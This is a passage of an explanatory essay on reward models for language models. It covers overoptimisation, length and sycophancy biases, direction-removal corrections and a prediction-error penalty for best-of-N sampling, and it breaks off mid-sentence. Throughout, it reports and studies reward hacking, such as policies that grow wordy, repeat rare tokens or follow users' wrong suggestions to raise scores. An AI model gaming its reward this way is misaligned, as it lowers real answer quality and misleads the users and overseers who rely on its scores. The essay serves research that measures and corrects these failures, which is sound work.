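# Does Regularised Generation Preserve a Reward Model's Biases?

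## What are reward models, and why pull outputs toward typical ones?

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and a response and outputs a score, a single number that estimates how good a human judge would find the response. Developers of large language models use reward models because training a chatbot and choosing among its answers both require many judgements, and human judgement is slow and expensive. The score is an imperfect proxy for the true reward, which is the quality people want, such as correctness. For example, some reward models give higher scores to longer answers even when the extra words add nothing.

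Any procedure that searches hard for high scores will tend to find responses that the reward model scores too highly. Some defences try to prevent this by keeping outputs close to typical ones, often by subtracting a penalty from the scores of unusual responses. Such a defence might remove a preference for longer responses, leave it unchanged or even strengthen it, depending on what the reward model learned and what counts as typical under the defence.

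### Learning a score from comparisons

*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) describes the usual procedure. Developers fine-tune a language model on good demonstrations, then sample two answers from it for each prompt, and a human labeller marks the better one. This gives a set of preference pairs, each with a preferred answer y⁺ and a rejected answer y⁻ to the same prompt x.

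To get from pairs to scores, developers assume the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons that dates from 1952. Under this model the probability that a judge prefers one answer to another depends only on the gap between their scores:

P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Training then adjusts the network to make the recorded choices as probable as possible, which means minimising the Bradley-Terry loss over all pairs:

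loss = −log σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻))

If the two scores are equal, the loss is about 0.69. It drops to 0.13 if the preferred answer leads by 2 points and rises to 2.13 if that answer trails by 2 points. Adding the same constant to every score doesn't change the loss, so a score has meaning only relative to other scores. The loss depends on which answer the labellers preferred but not on why they preferred it, so any property that helps predict their choices, including length, can help reduce it.

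The network itself is usually a language model with one small addition. A language model turns text into long vectors of numbers, its hidden states, one for each token (a word or piece of a word) at each layer. As Lambert (2025) explains in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, the most common design takes the final layer's hidden state at the last token and passes it through a linear layer, so that

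r(x, y) = w · h(x, y) + b

Here h is the hidden state, w is a learned vector of weights and b is a constant. The entries of h are the reward-model features. The input affects the score only through these features, which is why several defences check them for problems.

### Two ways of optimising against the score

The simpler way is best-of-N sampling. The language model produces N responses to a prompt, the reward model scores them all, and the user gets the one with the highest score. The language model's weights don't change. Lambert notes that the "Pro" tiers of chat products, which spend extra computation on each query, often use related techniques.

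The other way is reinforcement learning, which changes the weights so that high-scoring responses become more probable. Researchers call the language model a policy in this setting, written π, and treat it as a probability distribution over responses. Left to itself, training of this sort can wander a long way from the model it started with, so developers add a charge for distance. The objective is to maximise

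E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

where the expectation runs over responses from π, and π₀ is the reference policy, normally the fine-tuned model before reinforcement learning. KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, the average of log π(y|x) − log π₀(y|x) over responses drawn from π. It is zero when the two policies agree and grows as π puts probability on responses that π₀ would rarely produce. The coefficient β sets the price. By Lambert's account this penalty is the most popular way of restraining optimisation as of 2026.

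The objective has an exact solution, which Rafailov and colleagues use as the starting point for their own method:

π*(y|x) = π₀(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

Z(x) is the constant that makes the probabilities sum to one. Substituting π* into the objective gives −β · KL(π ‖ π*) plus a term that does not depend on π. A KL divergence is smallest, at zero, when its two arguments are equal, so π* is the optimum. The best policy is therefore the reference policy reweighted by the exponential of the score. If two responses are equally probable under π₀, their scores are one point apart, and β is 0.5, the optimal policy produces the higher-scoring one about 7.4 times as often as the other, whether the extra point came from better reasoning or from more words.

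Best-of-N has no explicit penalty, but its divergence from the reference policy is also limited. The standard formula for this divergence is log N − (N − 1)/N, which gives about 1.8 for 16 samples and about 8.0 for 8,192. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, ran best-of-N with up to 8,192 samples. They also approximated the reweighted policy above by giving each of 8,192 sampled responses a weight that grows exponentially with its score. The best attainable true reward grew similarly with the amount of preference data under both procedures.

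### Reward hacking

Reward hacking means raising the score by exploiting the reward model's errors, without raising the true reward. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian et al., 2026) defines the term more narrowly, as optimisation that raises the score while degrading the true objective. A model that becomes wordier but no more accurate is hacking its reward under the first definition, but arguably not under the second.

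The classic measurement comes from Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human labels were too expensive for the purpose, so they appointed a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the "gold" standard, used it to label pairs of responses, and trained smaller reward models on those labels. They then optimised against a small model and watched the gold score. It rose and later fell, while the small model's own score kept climbing. For best-of-N the gold score followed a simple curve,

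R = d · (a − b·d), with d = √KL

which peaks at d = a/2b and declines from there. They settled on this form with N no larger than 1,000 and then checked it at 60,000, where it held up.

The same pattern appears when the true reward is simply correctness. *From Curiosity to Caution* (Yu, Wu and Block, 2026) sampled answers to grade-school arithmetic problems (the GSM8K benchmark) from a small Llama model and used a public reward model to choose among them. Accuracy peaked at 79.3 per cent and had dropped to 71.5 per cent by N = 512. On a harder set of reasoning tasks, it fell from a peak of 17.3 per cent to 1.7 per cent, by which point the extra samples had only given the reward model more chances to pick a wrong answer. Reinforcement learning can produce the same pattern. In one medical training run in *Rubric Dropout* (2026), where the score came from written grading criteria, the true score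 peaked at 31.2 per cent near step 240, then declined as the training score rose to 72 per cent.

More preference data postpones the decline, but the benefit grows slowly. Aouad and colleagues varied the number of comparisons from 600 to 300,000 and found that the peak gain in true reward grew roughly with the square root of the logarithm of that number. (A plain logarithm fitted their main series almost as well, with an R² of 0.990 against 0.992.) If the gain were simply proportional to that square root, going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons would increase it by about 40 per cent. Collecting more comparisons is therefore an expensive way to make strong optimisation safe, which is partly why restraining the optimisation is appealing.

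The gold-model experiments cannot detect biases in the gold model itself. Both Gao and colleagues and Aouad and colleagues treat a large reward model's scores as the true reward. If that model scores long answers higher for their length, the extra score counts as true reward, and the curves in either paper cannot show that it is a mistake. Gao and colleagues acknowledge more generally that their setup does not cover the gap between the labels and what people really want.

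### Why typical responses seem safer

The argument for distribution-based defences starts with the reward model's training data. In the procedure above, the labelled pairs are samples from the fine-tuned model, so the reward model has been corrected on responses of that kind and little else. Rafailov and colleagues justify the KL penalty as a way to keep the policy near the distribution on which the reward model is accurate. Wang and colleagues describe how strong optimisation pushes a policy into regions that the training data barely covered, where superficial correlates of quality dominate the score.

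*CoRe* (2026), a paper on video generators, illustrates this by plotting the features that feed the final layer of a reward model, for real videos and for videos from a generator trained against that model. The two groups hardly mix, with only 1.3 per cent of a sample's nearest neighbours belonging to the other group. Real videos spread along a line from low scores to high ones. The generated videos sit past the high end of that line, where the reward model had no supervision, and they receive uniformly high scores. Lambert gives a similar example for text, in which a policy learns to repeat rare tokens because an accident of training made them score well.

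If reward hacking works this way, the remedy is to trust the score only on typical responses and penalise atypical ones. Errors like the one in the video example are off-distribution errors, meaning that they appear only on responses unlike the reference distribution, the set of responses that a defence treats as normal.

A reward model can also make systematic errors when scoring typical outputs, before any optimisation has taken place. Such an error is called an in-distribution bias. In *Loose lips sink ships* (2023), a reward model scored 4,000 outputs of an ordinary fine-tuned model, and its scores rose strongly with length. This correlation alone doesn't establish a bias, since longer answers may really be better, but controlled comparisons point to real effects in both directions. In *One Bias After Another* (2026), one reward model picked out correct answers more often when they were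 wordy, and four others did so more often when they were concise.

Gao and colleagues had already used length to illustrate both failures. In one case, longer answers really are better throughout the training data, and the rule breaks down only at lengths not found in that data. In the other, length correlates with quality because informative answers tend to be longer. The reward model learns to reward length, so selection yields longer answers that are no more informative, even when those answers resemble the training data.

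They also connected the two kinds of failure to the two terms of their curve. Suppose the score is the true reward plus independent noise, both normally distributed with equal variance. Each point of score gained by selection then adds half a point of true reward on average, so true reward keeps rising, but more slowly than the score. They attribute this slower rise to errors present everywhere, and the eventual fall in true reward mainly to failures outside the training distribution. This is an interpretation of fitted curves, and no experiment has isolated the two effects. It is also incomplete, because a bias toward length will lower accuracy wherever the long answers in a pool are wrong more often. But if it is even roughly right, a defence could eliminate the fall and leave an in-distribution bias unchanged.

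### Three answers to a sum

Consider three answers to "What is 17 + 26?" The first is "43". The second adds the tens, adds the units, carries the one, checks the result and gets 43. The third has the same length and layout as the second, but drops the carried one and gets 33. Suppose a reward model gives 2 points for a right answer and 3 points for a long one, so that the scores are 2, 5 and 3.

The first two answers are equally correct, so the 3-point difference between their scores is entirely length bias. This bias is harmful when the choice is between the short right answer and the long wrong one, because the wrong one scores higher. When all three are in the pool, however, best-of-N returns the long right answer. Accuracy on this question is then perfect, so a test that measured only accuracy would not detect the bias.

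Now add a defence that subtracts 3 points from any answer whose length is unusual for the reference distribution.

| Answer | Reference mixes short and long | Reference almost all short | Reference almost all long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short, right | 2 | 2 | −1 |
| Long, right | 5 | 2 | 5 |
| Long, wrong | 3 | 0 | 3 |

The reward model and its error are the same in all three columns. When the reference contains both short and long answers, neither length is unusual, so the penalty leaves the bias unchanged. When almost all the reference answers are short, the error is off-distribution and the penalty cancels it, though the cancellation is exact only because the penalty happens to equal the bias. When almost all the reference answers are long, the penalty applies to the correct short answer, and the long answer's advantage doubles from 3 points to 6.

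The phrase "typical features" hides this dependence because it combines two things from different sources. The features come from the reward model. Yu and colleagues take theirs from one of its hidden layers, while Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, take theirs from a compressed layer that they train to keep only what predicts preference. The designer sets what counts as typical by choosing a sample of responses. Miao and colleagues use outputs of the fine-tuned model before reinforcement learning. Yu and colleagues use the language model's own answers to the benchmark's training questions as an easily obtained substitute for the reward model's training data.

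The argument for trusting typical responses applies to those typical of the reward model's training data, so using the language model's typical responses as a substitute is questionable. The two sets may not match when a developer pairs a ready-made reward model with some other language model. Even a perfect match would guarantee only that the reward model was trained on similar responses. If labellers favoured length in the training pairs, or if longer responses there simply tended to be better, the reward model learned its bias from the most typical responses.

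## How does a preference for length become part of a reward model's features?

A reward model learns from which answers were chosen, without the reasons for the choices, so it can develop a length bias if longer answers are chosen more often. Training turns that tendency into a pattern in the hidden state that affects the score. Researchers can test this by removing the part of the hidden state that encodes length and rescoring the same answers.

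### Longer answers win more often

Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *From Lists to Emojis*, counted the words in several collections of preference pairs. In about 50,000 votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two chatbots, preferred answers averaged 192 words and rejected ones 160. In comparisons from the AlpacaEval benchmark, judged by the language model GPT-4, the averages were 325 and 239. The gap was narrower (198 against 175) in UltraFeedback, where GPT-4 rated each answer separately for qualities such as helpfulness and honesty. Zhang and colleagues suggest that rating these qualities separately made the labels depend less on presentation.

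*A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Xu and colleagues, 2023) reports how often the longer answer in a pair was labelled the better one in three datasets. This was true of 55.7 per cent of pairs in WebGPT, a question-answering set with human labels. The figure was 59.6 per cent in a set of technical questions labelled by upvotes, and 63.1 per cent in RLCD, a set of synthetic dialogues.

Longer answers are sometimes better. In *Leveraging Domain Knowledge for Efficient Reward Modelling in RLHF* (2024), domain experts compared summaries of product reviews. The summaries they preferred averaged 85 words and the others 67, because the longer ones contained more specifics from the reviews. Users also sometimes ask for a long answer, which is one reason *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) leaves open whether the correlation between length and preference should be zero.

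Raters' preference for length also varies with the task and the instructions. *News Summarization and Evaluation in the Era of GPT-3* (2022) reports correlations of only 0.17 and 0.02, on two news datasets, between a summary's extra length and its extra votes. Labellers for *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) favoured longer summaries within a limit of 24 to 48 tokens, so the paper uses a regression to estimate their preferences at equal length. Labellers for *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (2021) had to treat each summary's length as its budget and judge how well the summary used it. Length had an insignificant effect on quality, which suggests that clear instructions can remove some of the preference for length before a reward model is trained on the data.

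*Mitigating Length Bias in RLHF Through a Causal Lens* (Kim, Oh and Lee, 2026) separates deserved wins from biased ones by comparing the content of the two answers. A longer answer should win if its content is better, but if its content is no better than the other answer's, its win counts as length bias. This rule is hard to apply to ordinary preference pairs because adding content also adds length. Kim and colleagues therefore construct pairs that are rare in natural data, such as the same content at two lengths.

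### How a slight tilt comes to dominate the score

Suppose a reward model could see only which of two answers was longer. Under the Bradley-Terry loss, its best strategy would be to give the longer answer an advantage of

log(p / (1 − p)) points,

where p is the share of pairs that the longer answer wins. For WebGPT this comes to 0.23 points and for RLCD to 0.54. Advantages of this size would hardly matter if differences in content moved the score by several points.

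Singhal and colleagues found that content often had little effect on the reward model's score. They tracked the gap between the preferred and rejected answers' scores for every training pair over several passes through the data. For most pairs the gap stayed near zero, so the reward model had learned little that separated the two answers. Where the gap was large, the higher-scoring answer was usually the longer one, whether the labeller had preferred or rejected it. Among eight answers to the same prompt, the correlation between score and length was 0.72 on WebGPT, even though always choosing the longer answer matches only 55.7 per cent of the labels there.

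Another experiment balanced the data by dropping pairs until longer and shorter answers won equally often at each size of length difference. On WebGPT, the correlation between reward and length dropped to −0.13, but accuracy at predicting the labels fell from 61.5 to 52.6 per cent, barely better than guessing. On the technical questions, the correlation dropped from 0.55 to −0.09 and accuracy from 70 to 61.9 per cent, so that reward model had learned something besides length. On RLCD, the correlation only fell from 0.67 to 0.62. Balanced labels therefore do not guarantee an unbiased reward model, possibly because other features that predict the label in RLCD also correlate with length.

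The same amplification appears with other surface features. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) had a language model rewrite answers to exaggerate one feature at a time: length, list structure, jargon, flattery of the user or vagueness. They then compared reward models' choices with the majority vote of three people. On average, the features correlated at +0.36 with a strong reward model's choices and at −0.12 with the human judges' choices. The reward models' training data had only modest imbalances. For instance, when only one of two answers used jargon, the labellers had chosen it 54.4 per cent of the time. Yet on the pairs rewritten to exaggerate jargon, the reward models disagreed with the human majority more than half the time.

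Zhang and colleagues ran the most direct test of how bias in the training data affects a reward model's scores, by planting a bias themselves. They started with a filtered version of UltraFeedback containing 71,600 pairs and deleted every example with bold text or lists. Then they added a few pairs in which the preferred answer had the formatting and the rejected answer was the same text without it. They measured the effect by giving each trained reward model 200 pairs whose answers differed only in format.

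| Planted pairs, as a share of the data | Lists win | Bold text wins |
|---|---|---|
| None | 51.0% | 57.5% |
| 0.14% | 71.5% | 61.0% |
| 0.35% | 74.0% | 66.0% |
| 0.70% | 77.5% | 88.0% |

The smallest dose is at most about 100 pairs. This is probably enough because the two answers in a planted pair have the same content, so the model can reduce the loss only by using format. The rest of the data, with all such formatting deleted, contains no counterexamples. Length varies in every natural dataset, so the same dose of pairs that differ only in length might have a weaker effect.

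### What the base model contributes

The reward model in that experiment favoured the bold answer in 57.5 per cent of 200 test pairs, even though its training data contained no bold text. This is only about two standard errors above an even split, so it could be chance. The preference could also come from the language model that the reward model was initialised from.

Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, show that such leftovers exist. They gave ten leading reward models, some built on Meta's Llama and some on Google's Gemma, questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and had each model score every token in its vocabulary as a possible answer. The Llama-based models gave relatively high scores to words about individual achievement, such as "success", and the Gemma-based ones to words about relationships,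 such as "love". The underlying language models showed the same split in the probabilities they assigned to these words before any reward training.

To rule out differences in training data, Christian and colleagues trained their own reward models on both bases with the same preference pairs and settings. The gap between them was widest at the start, narrowed over roughly the first third of training, and then stopped narrowing. More data shrank it further, and about 100,000 pairs were enough to mitigate it. But reward models built on a third family, Qwen, still differed from both others after 100,000 pairs. A large gap also remained between two published reward models, one on each base, trained on more than 630,000 pairs. Their developers had used a regulariser that preserves the hidden states' ability to generate text. This may have also preserved the base models' preferences, though nobody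 has isolated that effect.

All of this evidence comes from one-word answers, whose length cannot vary. It shows that a reward model's features can carry preferences that did not come from its labels, but it doesn't show how much of any length bias arises this way.

### Finding a direction for length

The clearest evidence on how reward models encode length comes from *One Bias After Another*, by Daniel Fein, Max Lamparth and colleagues. They needed answers that differed in length but not in correctness. For each GSM8K problem they sampled up to 100 solutions from a small Llama model, checked the results, and kept one correct and one incorrect solution. The same model then rewrote the correct one to be at least two to three times longer with the same final answer. This gave a triplet for each question:

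- a concise correct answer, averaging 171 words;
- an incorrect answer, averaging 184 words;
- a verbose correct answer, averaging 477 words.

School arithmetic suits this purpose because a solution can be longer or shorter without being less correct. Fein and colleagues require only that a reward model choose the correct answer over the incorrect one equally often whether the correct answer is concise or verbose, which is a narrower standard than indifference to length.

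To find length in the features, they ran both kinds of correct answer through the reward model and recorded h, the final-layer hidden state at the last token. They averaged h over the verbose answers, averaged it over the concise ones, and subtracted:

d = mean(h | verbose) − mean(h | concise), p = d / ‖d‖

The vector p has length one and points from concise towards verbose. The number p · h measures how far a given answer lies along it. To remove the direction, they subtract that component from the hidden state before computing the score:

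h′ = h − α (p · h) p

Here α sets the strength of the removal, and α = 1 deletes the component completely. Fein and colleagues used α = 1 except in one experiment on stated confidence.

The score is linear in h, so the effect of the removal is easy to work out. With α = 1 the new score is

r′ = w · h′ + b = (w − (w · p) p) · h + b

Deleting p from the features is therefore the same as deleting it from the weights w. The product w · p is how many points the score gains per unit of movement towards verbosity. It is positive in a reward model that favours long answers and negative in one that penalises them, and deleting p sets it to zero in both cases.

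Removing p reduces the average score gap between verbose and concise answers to exactly zero on the answers used to define p, because that gap is w · d and d is a multiple of p. Individual questions can still show a gap in either direction.

Each answer to the sum "17 + 26" from the previous section can be described by two features. The first equals 1 if the answer is right, and the second equals 1 if it is long. With weights w = (2, 3), the short right answer scores 2, the long right answer scores 5 and the long wrong answer scores 3, as before. Removing the length direction, p = (0, 1), changes the weights to (2, 0). Both right answers then score 2, and the wrong one scores 0.

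### Accuracy before and after removal

Fein and colleagues tested five public reward models. Four are recent and score well on benchmarks. The fifth is from 2023 and uses DeBERTa, an older and smaller kind of language model. The table gives the percentage of questions on which each model scored the correct answer above the incorrect one.

| Reward model | Concise correct: before | after | Verbose correct: before | after |
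|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 49.5 | 45.8 | 83.7 | 46.6 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3 | 78.9 | 67.5 | 75.9 |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9 | 84.5 | 71.0 | 81.4 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2 | 81.9 | 56.2 | 75.5 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2 | 75.3 | 67.7 | 69.8 |

DeBERTa's accuracy on verbose answers fell from 83.7 to 46.6 per cent because it had depended on length. When the correct and incorrect answers were about equally long, DeBERTa chose the correct one 49.5 per cent of the time (first column), which is about chance. It did well on verbose answers only because the correct answer was then more than twice as long as the incorrect one. Removing the length direction removed that cue, and the model had no other way to identify the correct answer. The triplets contain no verbose incorrect answers, but DeBERTa would probably have chosen those just as readily.

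The four newer models err in the opposite direction. Skywork-Qwen-8B chose the correct answer 84.9 per cent of the time when it was concise and 71.0 per cent when it was verbose. The gap for AllenAI-Llama-8B was 25 points. A wrong answer should not score higher than a correct one, even if people might reasonably find 477 words too many for a school sum. Fein and colleagues attribute the reversal to overcorrection, since the developers had curated the training data to eliminate a preference for verbosity. That is plausible, but Fein and colleagues did not check it by training a version without the curation.

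In these models, which can distinguish correct answers from incorrect ones, removal recovers accuracy on the verbose answers and barely lowers it on the concise ones. AllenAI-Llama-8B gains 19 points, but Skywork-Llama-8B gains only 2, which is not statistically significant, and keeps most of its original gap. The three Skywork models share a training pipeline but have different base models, and their gaps before removal ranged from 7.5 to 13.9 points. A component inherited from the base models could explain some of that spread, but the models also differ in size.

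### Other prompts and best-of-N selection

A direction built from arithmetic answers might capture something peculiar to arithmetic, so Fein and colleagues applied it to RewardBench2, a benchmark of varied prompts that covers chat, reasoning and safety. For DeBERTa, the rank correlation between score and length fell from 0.611 to 0.067, so the direction also works beyond arithmetic. Average accuracy on the benchmark across the five models fell from 70.1 to 69.3 per cent. Fein and colleagues count this as no meaningful loss because it is well within a margin of 5 points, but that margin is generous, roughly equal to the spread among the top five models on the leaderboard.

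The newer models' correlations with length rose slightly after removal, for example from 0.369 to 0.441 for AllenAI-Llama-8B, which makes sense for models that had been penalising length. Their positive correlations before removal are more surprising, given how they treated verbose arithmetic. However, a correlation across a whole benchmark mixes prompts that need long answers with prompts that don't, and it does not control for quality. A reward model's scores can therefore correlate positively with length even if it gives a correct answer a lower score for being wordy.

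Best-of-N chooses among answers to the same prompt. To test this case, Fein and colleagues built a new direction from the two longest and two shortest of 64 sampled answers to each of 293 AlpacaEval prompts. They then measured the correlation between score and length within each of 512 other prompts. Its absolute value, averaged over the five models, fell from 0.10 to 0.04. An AI judge that adjusts for length favoured the new selections over the old ones for four of the reward models, with win rates between 51.5 and 54.4 per cent. For the fifth, AllenAI-Llama-8B, the win rate was only 46.2 per cent. Fein and colleagues did not match the longest and shortest samples for quality, so this direction may also contain some of what makes a longer answer better.

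How well a length correction appears to work depends heavily on whether the correlation between score and length is pooled across prompts or measured within each prompt. An earlier correction by Huang and colleagues, which fits one relation between score and length across all prompts, cut the pooled correlation from 0.316 to 0.037 on the same candidates. But the average correlation within prompts was 0.12, slightly worse than with no correction.

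On GSM8K, where correctness is checkable, the reward models chose among 64 sampled answers to each of 807 questions. The average within-question correlation fell from 0.076 to 0.007, and the average accuracy of the selected answers rose from 62.1 to 62.8 per cent. Almost all of that gain came from DeBERTa, whose accuracy rose from 32.8 to 36.4 per cent. None of the other four models changed by more than 0.2 points.

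The four models other than DeBERTa had little to gain from correction, because their uncorrected scores on these ordinary samples barely correlated with length (between −0.024 and 0.030, compared with 0.297 for DeBERTa). DeBERTa's length bias is thus present on typical responses. The newer models' bias against verbosity is clear on 477-word rewrites but barely visible among ordinary samples, so it may be closer to an off-distribution error. The correlations alone are not enough to establish this, because correct and incorrect samples may differ in length.

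### Biases that one direction does not capture

Fein and colleagues obtained similar results for hedging. When they put "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" in front of a correct answer, the reward models' accuracy in choosing it over an unhedged wrong answer fell by 22.6 points on average. After they removed one direction for hedging, the drop was below 4 points for every model. The reward models also favoured some answer slots over others in multiple-choice questions, and removing position directions reduced this bias less consistently. It cut the standard deviation of DeBERTa's accuracy across slots from 27.7 to 4.3 points on arithmetic questions, but only from 15.0 to 7.7 on MMLU, a test covering 57 academic subjects. It made no difference to Skywork-Llama-8B.

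The same treatment did not work for sycophancy, the tendency to agree with the user. The researchers added a suggested answer to each question and recorded how often the reward model followed it. Even on questions that the models otherwise got right, they followed a wrong suggestion between 24 and 63 per cent of the time. Removing a direction for agreement often reduced this, but it usually reduced useful agreement as well. On one set of reasoning tasks, removal reduced the rate at which Skywork-Qwen-8B followed wrong suggestions from 36.5 to 16.0 per cent. On questions that it got wrong without a suggestion, the rate at which it followed correct suggestions fell from 57.0 to 16.8 per cent.

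The arithmetic example shows how a removal can backfire like this. If the long answers that define the direction also tend to register as more correct, p could be (0.6, 0.8) instead of (0, 1). Removing p then changes the weights from (2, 3) to (−0.16, 0.12). The short right answer now scores −0.16, the long right answer −0.04 and the long wrong answer 0.12. The average gap along p necessarily disappears, but the wrong answer now ranks first.

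Fein and colleagues also class sensitivity to model style as entangled. They measured how much more probable a response was under one language model than under nine others, and correlated this with the reward. The correlations were mostly weak, averaging about 0.1 in size. However, all five reward models gave higher scores to text that resembled the output of one Qwen model, with correlations from 0.18 to 0.37. Fein and colleagues don't expect any single correction to work everywhere, because familiar phrasing can come with good content and the link may change from prompt to prompt.

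To get independent evidence, they trained a linear classifier to separate two groups of answers by their hidden states, removed the direction it had found, and trained another. They report the classifier's AUC, the probability that it ranks a random member of one group above a random member of the other, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The results across the five reward models were as follows.

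| Groups to separate | AUC at first | After removing one direction |
|---|---|---|
| Verbose and concise answers | 0.84 to 1.00 | 0.51 to 0.77 |
| Hedged and direct answers | 0.81 to 1.00 | 0.52 to 0.56 |
| Answer positions | 0.64 to 0.94 | 0.51 to 0.54 |
| Agreement with wrong and with right suggestions | 0.49 to 0.77 | 0.38 to 0.53 |
| Model styles | 0.66 to 0.85 | 0.53 to 0.62 |

Length and hedging fit the simple picture, except in Skywork-Qwen-0.6B, where a second classifier could still find length with an AUC of 0.77. The sycophancy results support the claim of entanglement, because the features barely distinguish helpful agreement from harmful agreement, so no direction would remove only the harmful kind. The evidence that style is entangled is weaker, because one direction accounts for most of what the classifier found in four of the five models, and the figures are similar to those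 for position.

The table also shows that a reward model whose features encode length more clearly is not necessarily more biased by it. Length was almost perfectly detectable in Skywork-Llama-8B, which had the smallest gap between concise and verbose accuracy, and least detectable in DeBERTa, which had the largest. Detection depends on how differently long and short answers are represented, whereas bias depends on the product w · p, which can be small even when the two groups are far apart. A typicality penalty that measures distance in the features could therefore be strongly affected by length even in a reward model whose score barely depends on it.

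Matching answers for length does not remove every bias either. *HARVE* (Liu, Bo and colleagues, 2026) uses pairs of legal and policy answers in which the flawed version was on average only 1 per cent longer than the sound one. Some reward models still failed badly on certain kinds of flaw, and one chose the sound answer only 21 per cent of the time when the flawed version left out necessary caveats. The researchers computed a separate direction for each kind of flaw and had to remove several together, which suggests that such weaknesses occupy a subspace of the features rather than a single "superficial" direction.

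A newer method suggests that the limit on removing sycophancy may be less firm. *BiasReducer* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) edits w along several directions and chooses the combination for each dataset. An AI judge found sycophancy in 3 and 4 per cent of the outputs from two language models trained against the edited reward model, compared with 11 and 8 per cent under the unedited one. The paper did not test whether useful agreement survived, which is where removing a single direction failed. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) argues that fixing one bias can redirect optimisation towards others, which may be another reason to correct several at once.

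### What the last layer leaves open

Removing a direction at the last layer works partly because of the architecture. The score is linear in the last layer's hidden states, so the average difference in score between two groups of answers depends only on the difference between their mean hidden states. There is therefore always a direction whose removal cancels the score difference on the sample, however complicated the computation that produced it. Experiments found that the same direction also works on new prompts and that removing it preserves most of the reward model's accuracy, neither of which the architecture guarantees.

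Neither finding shows how earlier layers handle length. A network could count tokens in its first few layers, or it could detect many cues of thoroughness and combine them only near the end. Either process would leave a direction for length in the final hidden state. The experiments also don't show whether the base model already had that direction or preference training created it. Applying the same procedure at every layer, before and after preference training, would help answer both questions.

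Removing a direction at the last layer leaves earlier layers unchanged. A penalty that uses an intermediate layer, like that of Yu and colleagues, would therefore respond to length exactly as it did before the correction, even if the score no longer depended on length.

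## How does a penalty on unusual features work in best-of-N sampling?

Yu and colleagues' defence, which they call "caution", changes how best-of-N uses the reward model's scores but doesn't change the reward model itself. A second, smaller network learns to predict the reward model's hidden states on ordinary responses. If its prediction for a new response is poor, the method treats that response as unusual and subtracts a penalty from its score. Best-of-N then returns the response with the highest adjusted score.

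The idea that prediction error signals unfamiliarity comes from research on game-playing agents, where it served the opposite purpose.

### Rewarding novelty, then penalising it

In some video games an agent scores points so rarely that it can play for a long time and learn almost nothing. One remedy is an exploration bonus, an extra reward for reaching unfamiliar situations. Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*, compute this bonus with two neural networks. The target network has random weights that never change, and it turns each game screen s into a vector f(s). The predictor network learns to reproduce those vectors on screens that the agent has already seen. The bonus is the squared distance between the two outputs:

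bonus(s) = ‖f̂(s) − f(s)‖²

The target's outputs have no meaning of their own and only give the predictor something to learn. The predictor matches them more accurately on screens similar to those it was trained on.

Burda and colleagues checked this with images of handwritten digits. They trained a predictor on many zeros and a varying number of examples of another digit, then measured its error on new images of that other digit. The error fell as the number of training examples rose. In Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game with sparse rewards, an agent that received only the bonus consistently found more than half of the rooms. Their best agent, which also received the game's score, often found 22 of the 24 rooms on the first level.

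Prediction error can be high for reasons other than novelty. Burda and colleagues list three: the quantity to be predicted may be random, the predictor may lack the information or capacity it needs, or training may fail to find the best predictor. An agent that earns a bonus for failing to predict the next screen could get stuck watching a television that shows static. Predicting the output of a fixed target network avoids this problem because that output depends only on the network's input. A predictor with enough capacity to represent the target avoids the second problem, but imperfect training can still cause errors.

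The opposite danger is that the predictor copies the target perfectly. It would then have no error on any input, so it could not detect novelty. Burda and colleagues report that a predictor trained in the ordinary way did not generalise that far in the digit experiment.

In *Offline Reinforcement Learning as Anti-Exploration*, Rezaeifar, Dadashi and colleagues (2021) subtracted a novelty bonus instead of adding it, to keep agents close to the actions in a fixed set of recordings. The agents learned from those recordings and could not try out unfamiliar actions. The researchers computed the bonus with a variational autoencoder, and there has been disagreement about whether random network distillation can do the same job.

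Nikulin, Kurenkov and colleagues (2023), in *Anti-Exploration by Random Network Distillation*, repeated an experiment in which Rezaeifar and colleagues had found random network distillation too weak to separate recorded actions from altered ones. This time it separated them about as well as an ensemble of 25 networks. The only relevant difference Nikulin and colleagues found in the earlier code was that its predictor had two fewer layers than the target, so it may have been too small to learn even the familiar data. They could not confirm this because the earlier paper did not list its final settings. They also found that a predictor larger than its target sometimes matched the target well on unfamiliar actions, so a predictor can also be too large.

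Even with a working detector, their agent at first performed poorly because gradient descent failed to find low-penalty actions. Best-of-N avoids this problem because it only ranks finished responses. However, Yang, Tao and colleagues (2024) argue in *Exploration and Anti-Exploration with Distributional Random Network Distillation* that the original method often discriminates too weakly between familiar and unfamiliar inputs, and they replace its single random target with a distribution of targets.

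### The algorithm step by step

Caution replaces the random target with part of the reward model. The procedure is as follows.

1. Freeze the reward model and take its hidden state at layer L as the target, T(x, y) = h_L(x, y). The default is L = 10.
2. Have the language model answer questions from the GSM8K training set, to get up to 5,000 examples of typical responses. Nobody needs to check whether the answers are right.
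3. Train a predictor P(x, y) to reproduce T(x, y) on those examples by minimising the squared error. The default predictor has as many layers as the target, but simpler ones.
4. For a new prompt, sample N responses and compute each one's score r(x, y) and prediction error α(x, y) = ‖P(x, y) − T(x, y)‖².
5. Standardise both quantities, using a separate set of responses, so that each has a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one.
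6. Return the response with the largest value of r(x, y) − λ · α(x, y).

The number λ sets the strength of the penalty, but Yu and colleagues use the symbol in two ways. In the formula above, the score always has a weight of one. In their experiments on penalty strength, λ is a mixing weight, and the adjusted score is

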